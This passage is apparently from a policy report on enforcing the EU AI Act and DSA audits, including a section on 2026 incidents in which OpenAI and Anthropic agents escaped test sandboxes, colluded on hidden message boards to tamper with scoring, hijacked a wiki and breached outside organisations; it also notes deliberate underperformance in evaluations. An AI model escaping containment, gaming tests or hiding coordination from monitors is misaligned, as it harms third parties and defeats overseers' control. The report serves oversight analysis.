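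Christoph thought the AI Office should routinely use its power to request information, asking every signatory to show how it was keeping its commitments. The office could then find weaknesses before companies came to treat them as normal, and it would have a baseline to compare a company with after a visible failure. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

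### Evaluating a model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has obtained is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk, without requesting documents first, to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board before the evaluation.

Article 92 does not specify whether a model must be on the market before the office can test it. If the Act's definition excludes unreleased models, the office would have to wait for the launch, even though the developer may have given notice of the model months earlier. The developer could still invite officials to test it sooner.

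Outside evaluators usually test a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send the model questions and receive its answers. Such tests may not reveal that a model is deliberately performing badly. Uuk cites the evaluation organisation METR, which warned in 2025 that its tests of OpenAI's o3 model could miss this behaviour and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

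The Act mentions APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means", and the implementing regulation lists more specific forms of access. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (its parameters), for access to the computers that host the model, and to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using it. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the list is not exhaustive. The developer must meet the deadline and remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

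CCIA Europe called the access that the draft regulation gave the Commission unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted the Commission to request access only as a last resort, and to use an API where possible. The concern about weights and source code is reasonable, since anyone who stole them could copy an expensive product. But an API is a poor substitute when evaluators need to know why a model behaves as it does. The final regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a developer has grounds to object if the Commission demands the weights for a test that it could run through an API.

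Uuk wanted the Commission to have explicit access to a version of the model without its safety measures as well as the version on sale. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still contain a lot of information about them, which someone may be able to extract by getting past the refusals. The final text does not mention such a version, but the ban on constraints that impede an evaluation could cover safeguards that stop testers from measuring what the model can do. The text also sets no minimum length for an evaluation, although Uuk argued that more capable models need longer tests.

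The Commission may also require a developer to disable any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Uuk supported this because a developer that can watch the tests could adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe objected that developers need logs to detect intruders, and that the Act requires them to protect models with systemic risk. Switching off the logs could make it harder to find out who was responsible if someone stole the weights during an evaluation. The final regulation allows the Commission to require developers to disable logging only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. CCIA Europe's alternative, a controlled environment that keeps the logs and protects the tests, seems better if the developer cannot see into it.

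### Choosing outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It also considers whether the expert has carried out earlier evaluations for the Commission. The Commission weighs these factors, so an expert who worked for a developer six months ago is not automatically excluded.

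Other EU bodies have stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency, as Uuk notes, bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare interests going back five years. A similar bar in AI might leave very few people who know how to test the most capable models. Uuk therefore proposed accepting people straight from industry until August 2028 and tightening the limits after that. Uuk also wanted experts to wait 12 months after an appointment before working for a developer, since someone hoping for a job might be lenient with a future employer. The final regulation contains no such waiting period.

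The Commission accepted some criticisms of the draft. Experts now have to declare their interests, as Uuk recommended. Developers can object to an expert if they give reasons, as CCIA Europe had wanted. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

CCIA Europe also opposed appointing members of the scientific panel directly, arguing that the Act does not task the panel with evaluating models. This argument is weak because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. The association's concern about conflicts of interest is more convincing, since a panel member could vote for an alert about a model and then accept an appointment to check whether the alert was right.

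The public may never learn the result. Uuk asked for published summaries of evaluations and for a formal way for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence during proceedings. The regulation provides neither. If a downstream company's complaint led to the case, the company can comment before the Commission closes it. Apart from that, enforcement could easily become what Parker criticised in meta-regulation, a private exchange between one regulator and one company.

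### Requiring changes to a model

If the AI Office finds a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer fix it, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission can request measures to comply with the Act, measures to reduce a systemic risk, and restrictions on a model's sale, up to its withdrawal or recall.

The Commission can ask for risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It does not have to show that anyone has suffered harm. Article 93 has no separate test for withdrawal or recall, which is strange because taking a model off the market is much more drastic than adding a safeguard. However, the requirement of necessity should prevent withdrawal or recall over a minor breach.

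The Commission's power to demand compliance also has a gap. Article 93 refers to the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as those on documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative, but not to the safety duties in Article 55. If a developer skipped its risk assessment, the Commission could fine it, or evaluate the model and then ask for measures against any serious risk it found. But the article does not clearly let the Commission order the developer to do the assessment. Both Christoph and the Future of Life Institute describe the power as covering a developer's obligations in general, which may be what legislators intended, but the text is narrower.

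Article 93 is mainly useful for models already on the market, because a company cannot withdraw or recall a model it has never supplied. The power to restrict a model's availability might cover a planned launch, and the Commission might ask for safeguards before release if it could evaluate the model first.

The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue before requesting measures. During this dialogue, a developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make these commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle a case without a formal finding that it broke the law. Commitments can bring safeguards into use without years of litigation, but vague ones would let the company end the case while changing little. The Commission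 can reopen proceedings if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### Interim measures

Investigating a complex model could take months, and a dangerous model could do harm in the meantime. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act.

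This power is the most obviously suited to use before release, because it can allow the Commission to keep a model off the market. The Commission would need evidence of a breach, such as a failure to notify it of the model or to assess the model's risks; danger alone would not be enough. The developer might still argue that the Act did not yet cover the model.

CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no right to create a power to impose interim measures. It said the AI Act and the EU's general law on market surveillance allow such measures only against AI systems, which are finished products, and an implementing regulation cannot extend them to models. It also warned that an order against one model could disrupt many products built on it, and that recalling an open-source model might be technically impossible. It wanted the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to require evidence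 of a "direct and immediate" risk and give the developer a right to be heard. Uuk strongly supported interim measures, citing the precautionary principle in EU law and how quickly a model's failures can spread to other companies and their customers.

Uuk's points explain why the power would be useful, but they do not answer the legal objection. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither provision mentions interim measures. The Commission's best defence is probably that Article 93 already lets it ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation merely provides a quicker way of doing so. That defence is weaker for an unreleased model, and the Act sets no specific fine for disobeying an interim order. The objection is serious, but independent lawyers do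 not seem to have taken it up in public, so for now it is mainly an industry argument.

The complaint about the right to be heard is easier to answer. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the market surveillance law, including the right to be heard that CCIA Europe wanted. According to a recital of the Act, these rights apply wherever the Act does not give developers more specific ones.

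The Commission kept the power despite the objections. It also kept the rule that it can order interim measures only before proceedings open, a limit Uuk called arbitrary. If an urgent danger appears later, the Commission will have to rely on Article 93.

### Fines and the developer's defence

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, or 30% of a year's revenue. The fine must be proportionate, taking account of how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

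The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules for developers, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every ground.

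The Commission can fine a developer only after a breach, but the breach may occur before any harm. For example, the Commission could fine a developer for hiding the results of a worrying test, even if nobody had yet misused the model. In principle, the breach could occur before the model's release, if the developer failed to notify the Commission of it in time.

The Commission's power to impose periodic penalty payments, which a company would owe for as long as it failed to comply, is less certain. Article 101 refers to these payments but does not specify when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap, but the final regulation mentions the payments only in its rules on time limits. A rich company might therefore decide that it can afford a single fine and carry on as before, although continued non-compliance could lead to another fine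 or to the withdrawal of the model.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and give it a chance to respond. The Commission can use its other powers before it formally opens proceedings, and much of the investigation may already be over by then. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The draft had set a minimum of 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The Commission may extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons.

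The developer can also see the evidence against it, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, on condition that they do not pass on what they learn. This lets the developer test the Commission's case without giving its employees a competitor's secrets. The Commission does not share its internal documents, and in exceptional cases it can withhold other documents too.

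If the developer challenges a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues over time, from its end. Any step in the Commission's investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. For a breach that ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would normally have until March 2032, but a request in March 2031 would extend the period to March 2036. Further requests could extend it only to March 2037, not counting any time the case spent in court. CCIA Europe wanted each step to pause the period instead of restarting it. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and similar rules on restarting the period apply.

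### Staff and expertise

The AI Office needs staff who can do all this. A Commission official said in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. These counts probably overlap. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

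The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people. In a report that Christoph cites, the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since added to the office's workload by making it responsible for some AI systems as well.

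Hiring outside evaluators could help, but Christoph says few people are qualified to assess the most capable models. The Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives neither a budget for evaluations nor the number of evaluators under contract, so it is hard to judge how many models the office could test in a year. It mentions the scientific panel, which had recently held its first meeting, and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

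In response to these doubts, the Commission says that the AI Office has built the structures and skills it needs and will continue, and perhaps intensify, its dialogues with developers. This is more plausible than it would seem from the staff figures alone, because only a small number of companies are at the frontier. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on these companies and to act early rather than wait for a major incident. A few dozen people could read the companies' reports closely and ask good questions. Testing several companies' models in depth at the same time would be much harder, especially if the office also had to defend a fine in court.

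Gilad thought meta-regulation also needs political support, which is uncertain too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened serious consequences. Researchers and civil society groups still urged the Commission to use its new AI powers "with confidence and resolve". By October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology policy, said the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

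## The OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents of 2026

AI companies test how well their models can hack so that they know what a criminal could do with them. They try to run these tests in environments cut off from the internet. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) escaped from such environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into the systems of outside organisations. The Commission is now deciding whether to open formal investigations. Its main difficulty is that the agents escaped during testing, and the AI Act largely exempts testing before release.

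### What happened

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

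OpenAI had been running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the models being tested got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it a prototype "not intended for release".

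OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents joined it. In their written reasoning, the motive they gave most often was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. They rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

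OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, according to Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which draws on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI's monitoring apparently missed the first board, and staff found it only about two months later, when an unrelated outage led them to it. They reset the board and closed the security holes that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that the company had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

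OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, a Claude model reached the internet during a test involving an outside company's evaluation environment, then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of a different organisation. The earliest case dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and told the affected organisations on 27 July.

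Anthropic says that its models wrongly believed they were still inside a simulation, in which case better isolation might have been enough to prevent the harm. At OpenAI, however, some of the agents appear to have recognised that what they were doing was illegitimate. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-appointed group of 40 experts, attributed the OpenAI case to both poor security and the agents' own behaviour. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the immediate lesson as OpenAI's failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that agents trained by today's methods may develop their own aims, deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find that uncertainty reassuring.

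### The Commission's response

When the companies made their disclosures in July, the Commission could not yet compel them to say more, because its powers over AI developers began on 2 August. Both companies gave it documents voluntarily. Euractiv reported at the time that OpenAI had also notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act.

The Commission's statements indicate that it followed up with two rounds of formal requests for information, on different subjects. Some news reports date the requests to late August and others to October.

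The Commission's August questions to developers were general. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August), Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. It had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected the models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some developers did not receive the request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

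The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, which probably explains why some reports describe the safety requests as much broader than they were. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, a Reuters story from October, says more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security. Euractiv's account is more reliable on this point because it quotes Virkkunen on how the safety requests were limited.

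On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control. Virkkunen said in opening remarks that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic was whether models ran in environments they could not escape. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, which match those of the August round. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office had sent both companies requests after judging their voluntary documents insufficient.

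The Commission confirmed on 25 November that it had sent requests about the incidents themselves. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* names OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients and says the panel had contributed questions since its meeting on 9 October. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The Commission has not said when it sent the requests, but Bloomberg's sources put them in October, which fits the date of the panel's meeting.

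On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month, although the decision might slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. An investigation could eventually lead to a fine, but opening one would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

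### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exemptions that the companies could rely on. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes this exemption as narrow and arguably limited to models that a company trains and uses internally for research alone. OpenAI never meant to release its prototype, so it could try to claim this exemption. But it sells AI products and would have to show that the prototype had no commercial purpose.

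Article 2(8) is a bigger obstacle for the Commission. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters, who works at the think tank CEP, concludes that the exemption probably covers the Hugging Face incident, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to developers whose models are on the market. After the Euronews report, lawyers similarly argued that the exemption puts the companies' testing out of the Commission's reach.

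The same paragraph of Article 2 excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. This exclusion may not answer the lawyers' argument, even when an agent breaks into a real company. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Neither company set out to run such a trial on Hugging Face or anyone else.

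Recital 97, which explains the rules for general-purpose models, partly supports the companies. It states that developers' duties apply once a model is on the market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used before then only for research, development and prototyping. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to add a duty missing from the articles.

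The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support a broader reading. Under them, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Developers of models with systemic risk are supposed to assess and reduce the risks throughout that period. Virkkunen also told Reuters in October that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle.

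The wording of Article 55 also supports the Commission, because the risks that developers must assess and reduce include those from a model's development. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would add little. The companies could reply that the word still has a purpose, because it requires a developer that releases a model to deal with any risks that arose while the model was being built. On that reading, the duty begins only at release and never applies to a model that is not released. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could adopt the companies' reading.

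People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the company would have broken the law by failing to foresee that agents might escape during testing and to prepare for it. The facts support this well in OpenAI's case, since the company had weeks of warning signs and had already seen the agents' message board come back after a reset. But a poor risk assessment breaches the law only if the law required one at that stage, so the Commission still needs to identify a duty that applied during the tests.

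The Commission could look to the rules for models already on the market. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, and that OpenAI therefore had to secure it and report serious incidents. If Sol was already on sale during the tests, they did not take place "prior to" its release, and Article 2(8) would not exempt them. The same would apply to any Claude model that Anthropic was already selling at the time of its incidents. The weakness of this approach is that Sol accounted for only about a twentieth of the activity at OpenAI.

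The Commission could also argue that the prototype was part of a model already subject to the Act. Its guidelines would count the prototype and a product on the EU market as a single model if they shared a pre-training run. OpenAI's statement that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol does not establish that the two shared a run, because models of similar size can come from separate runs. The AI Office can demand the training records to check whether they did.

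Both companies have also signed the code of practice, so the AI Office can ask whether they followed their safety frameworks when they planned these tests. A company that breaks a commitment in the code does not automatically breach the Act, but it would find it harder to argue that it managed its risks properly.

Timing is a further problem, because the known breaches of outside organisations happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the companies could object to a fine for conduct that predates the power. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found failings that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that a company never corrected. It has asked the companies what they have changed since the incidents, and their answers could provide evidence of such failings.

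The wording of the Act favors the lawyers' argument about a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, but the Commission's argument about models that were already on the market.

### Relying on the companies' own accounts

Küsters writes that the public knows only what two companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face, chose to disclose about the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help but could not tell whose agents were responsible. The public learned whose they were from OpenAI.

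Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic had also missed the breaches since April. It found them within two days once it looked, which suggests that the evidence had been in its records all along. If an authority had asked Anthropic in June whether any model had escaped, Anthropic could have answered honestly but wrongly.

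In another OpenAI incident, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Independent researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before that, as The Next Web recounts in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it an incident report but would not say when. The date matters because the Act does not allow undue delay in reporting.

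It is unclear whether the Act required that report, because the code's reporting deadlines depend mostly on the type of harm, and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. OpenAI's notifications about the wiki and Hugging Face show that companies can report such incidents to the Commission even when they may not have to. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the code or in guidance on Article 55, how developers should report serious incidents that happen before release. The model is aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on flights by certified aircraft.

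METR's investigation was more independent than a company's report on itself. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. In the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, they say that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they noted.

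But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would need to know all of this to assess OpenAI's risk management. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators also neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims.

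The Commission's formal requests are a partial remedy. A company that volunteers information can choose the period and topics it covers, whereas the AI Office asked about all breaches of containment and can seek a fine if the answer is incorrect or incomplete. The Office still relies on the company to have noticed what happened. To check the answers, it would have to evaluate the models or examine the original records, and its power to do so before a model's release is subject to the same dispute over the exemption.

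### What the possible outcomes would mean

If the Commission found a breach covering the research prototype and the Court upheld that finding, developers would have to treat their internal tests as part of the risk management that the Act requires. They would have to assess the danger of a test before running it, and the AI Office could demand that assessment while the model was still in the laboratory. This would give the Commission ex ante power over the period when a new model's abilities are least understood, without requiring it to approve each test.

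A decision limited to released models would be easier to defend in court but would bring less under supervision. It could also encourage developers to run their riskiest experiments only on models they did not plan to sell, because they would face legal duties when they tested a product already on sale but none when they tested a more capable prototype.

The case could also end with binding commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic might promise stricter isolation, faster reporting of escapes and access for outside investigators, and the Commission would then close the case without deciding what Article 2(8) means. These commitments could improve safety sooner than years of litigation would, especially if the AI Office could check them during testing. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office has been asking experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of models with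 systemic risk, which presumably means placing evaluators inside the companies. But the commitments would not bind other developers, who could still rely on the exemption.

If the Commission drops the matter or loses in court because of the exemption, compulsory supervision will in practice begin only when a model is released. Before release, officials would depend on the code of practice and on what companies chose to tell them. The EU could change this only by amending the Act, perhaps to require developers to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not they intend to sell the model. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the case might establish more of the facts in the meantime.

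## Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA has required the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their own systemic risks since 2023, two years before the AI Act required this of AI developers. Each company must also pay an outside auditor to check its compliance, and must then publish the results. The AI Act does not require developers to do either. Several rounds of these reports are now public, and they show how companies respond when a law requires them to manage broad social risks but leaves most of the method to them.

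### The yearly cycle

Platforms and search engines must publish their EU user numbers every six months. Under Article 33, the Commission designates any service that averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The stricter duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company.

Article 34 requires the company to assess the systemic risks that come from the design, operation or use of its service. They fall into four groups:

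- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression;
- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The DSA does not define "systemic" or "civic discourse", so companies have considerable room to interpret both terms. They must consider how their recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising affect each risk. They must carry out an assessment every year and before launching any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Companies judge for themselves which features meet this test, and they do not need the Commission's approval to launch them.

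Under Article 35, the company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It might redesign a feature, change what its algorithm recommends or hire more moderators. It must also consider how these measures affect fundamental rights. For instance, a filter that catches more terrorist propaganda usually also removes more lawful posts by mistake.

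Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks at least once a year whether the company has met these duties and the DSA's other due diligence rules, such as those on handling complaints and labelling advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how audits work. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. If the result is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to write an implementation report in which it either accepts the recommendations or explains why it rejects them and what it will do instead.

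Article 42 gives the company three months from receiving the audit report to publish it, along with the risk assessment, the measures taken and the implementation report. The company can remove confidential information from the public versions but not from those it sends to the Commission. According to an article in Lawfare, the assessments may be out of date by the time the public can read them. The first companies assessed their risks in August 2023, and the public saw the results in late November 2024.

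Article 40 gives researchers a way to check the companies' claims. They can ask for publicly accessible data from a service. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them, although the detailed procedure has existed only since October 2025.

### Codes of conduct

The DSA also provides for co-regulation through voluntary codes of conduct, which the Commission encourages companies to draw up under Article 45. When a significant systemic risk affects several large services, the Commission can invite the companies to write a code together with public authorities and civil society groups. Codes on hate speech and disinformation are already in use. The disinformation code covers much legal speech, so the Commission can use it to press for action where a legislature would find it hard to write a ban.

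Article 35 suggests joining a code of conduct as one way to reduce risk. Joining does not prove that a company complies with the DSA, but the Commission can take an unexplained refusal into account when deciding whether a company has broken the law. Once a company signs, the yearly audit covers its commitments under the code as well as its legal duties. The AI code of practice has no such audit. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), auditors in 2025 found that companies broadly complied with the hate speech code, but results were uneven for the commitments about removing content.

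### Pornhub and age verification

Pornhub's handling of the risk that children will use its site shows how the parts of the cycle work together. Article 34 includes the protection of minors in its fourth group of risks. Article 28 separately requires platforms that minors can use to provide those minors with a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission published guidelines on how to do so in July 2025.

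EU officials have called on Pornhub to verify the age of all visitors. Pornhub again refused in its 2026 risk assessment, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The company argued that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and could endanger adult users' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

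Pornhub's argument has some merit. Some visitors would probably move to sites with weaker rules, and a record of who watches pornography would be very sensitive if it leaked. But these objections to one remedy do not show that Pornhub protects children adequately without it. The company also has a commercial reason to oppose anything that makes adults leave. Publication at least lets outsiders compare the company's reasoning with its auditor's.

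However, the audit did not change the outcome. An auditor can recommend a measure but cannot order it, and a second negative rating has no automatic consequence. The Commission's guidelines are not binding either. If a company disagrees with its auditor every year, only the Commission can compel it to act, by finding a breach and imposing a fine.

### What the audits found

Pornhub was not unusual in failing its audit overall. KPMG, itself an audit and consulting firm, compared the 23 audit reports published in 2025 with the 19 from the year before. Of the 23 services, 19 received a negative overall opinion. The conclusions on individual duties were much better:

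| Conclusions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These results are compatible because a single negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose a company had 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each of them, independently of the others. Its chance of passing them all would be:

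0.94^50 ≈ 0.045

That is less than 5%. Real failures are not independent, but the example shows why the overall opinion does little to distinguish a careless company from one that made a single mistake.

The conclusions on risk management are more informative. In 2025 only 32% of services received a fully positive conclusion on the main duty to assess risks, and 30% on the duty to reduce them. Negative conclusions were also rare, at 5% and 9%. Auditors mostly chose "positive with comments", which KPMG attributes to the broad and subjective wording of Articles 34 and 35. In their comments, auditors often asked for better documentation, especially of how companies assess new products. They also wanted companies to tie their measures to measurable controls.

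For almost a fifth of services, the auditor reached no conclusion on these duties. Several of these services were social media platforms that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors may understandably not want to prejudge an official case, but as a result, some of the services that worry regulators most have no audit conclusion on these duties.

Auditors also treated similar situations differently. X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The Commission's formula does not seem to allow a negative opinion on that basis. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, and their auditor gave no overall opinion. Some auditors mainly tested a company's internal controls, while others examined the results directly, and not all disclosed which method they used for each duty.

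### What the risk assessments contain

The risk assessments covered by the audits are hard to compare, although the European Commission, when it adopted the audit rules, expected the published audits to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". Broughton Micova (2024) found in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* that in the first round each company grouped the risks in its own way. Amazon used four broad categories, while Google worked from 40 statements of risk. TikTok reduced public health to medical misinformation. Some variation is reasonable, since a marketplace and a video app pose different dangers, but it obscures whether one company manages a shared risk better than another.

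In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, examined three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, concentrating on fundamental rights. The reports, each more than 100 pages long, became easier to read, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content. The reports usually listed risks without explaining how the company had judged the severity and likelihood of each. In 2025, for example, TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" but did not show how it had reached that rating or which rights were most at risk. X sorted its risks into three tiers without publishing the thresholds between them.

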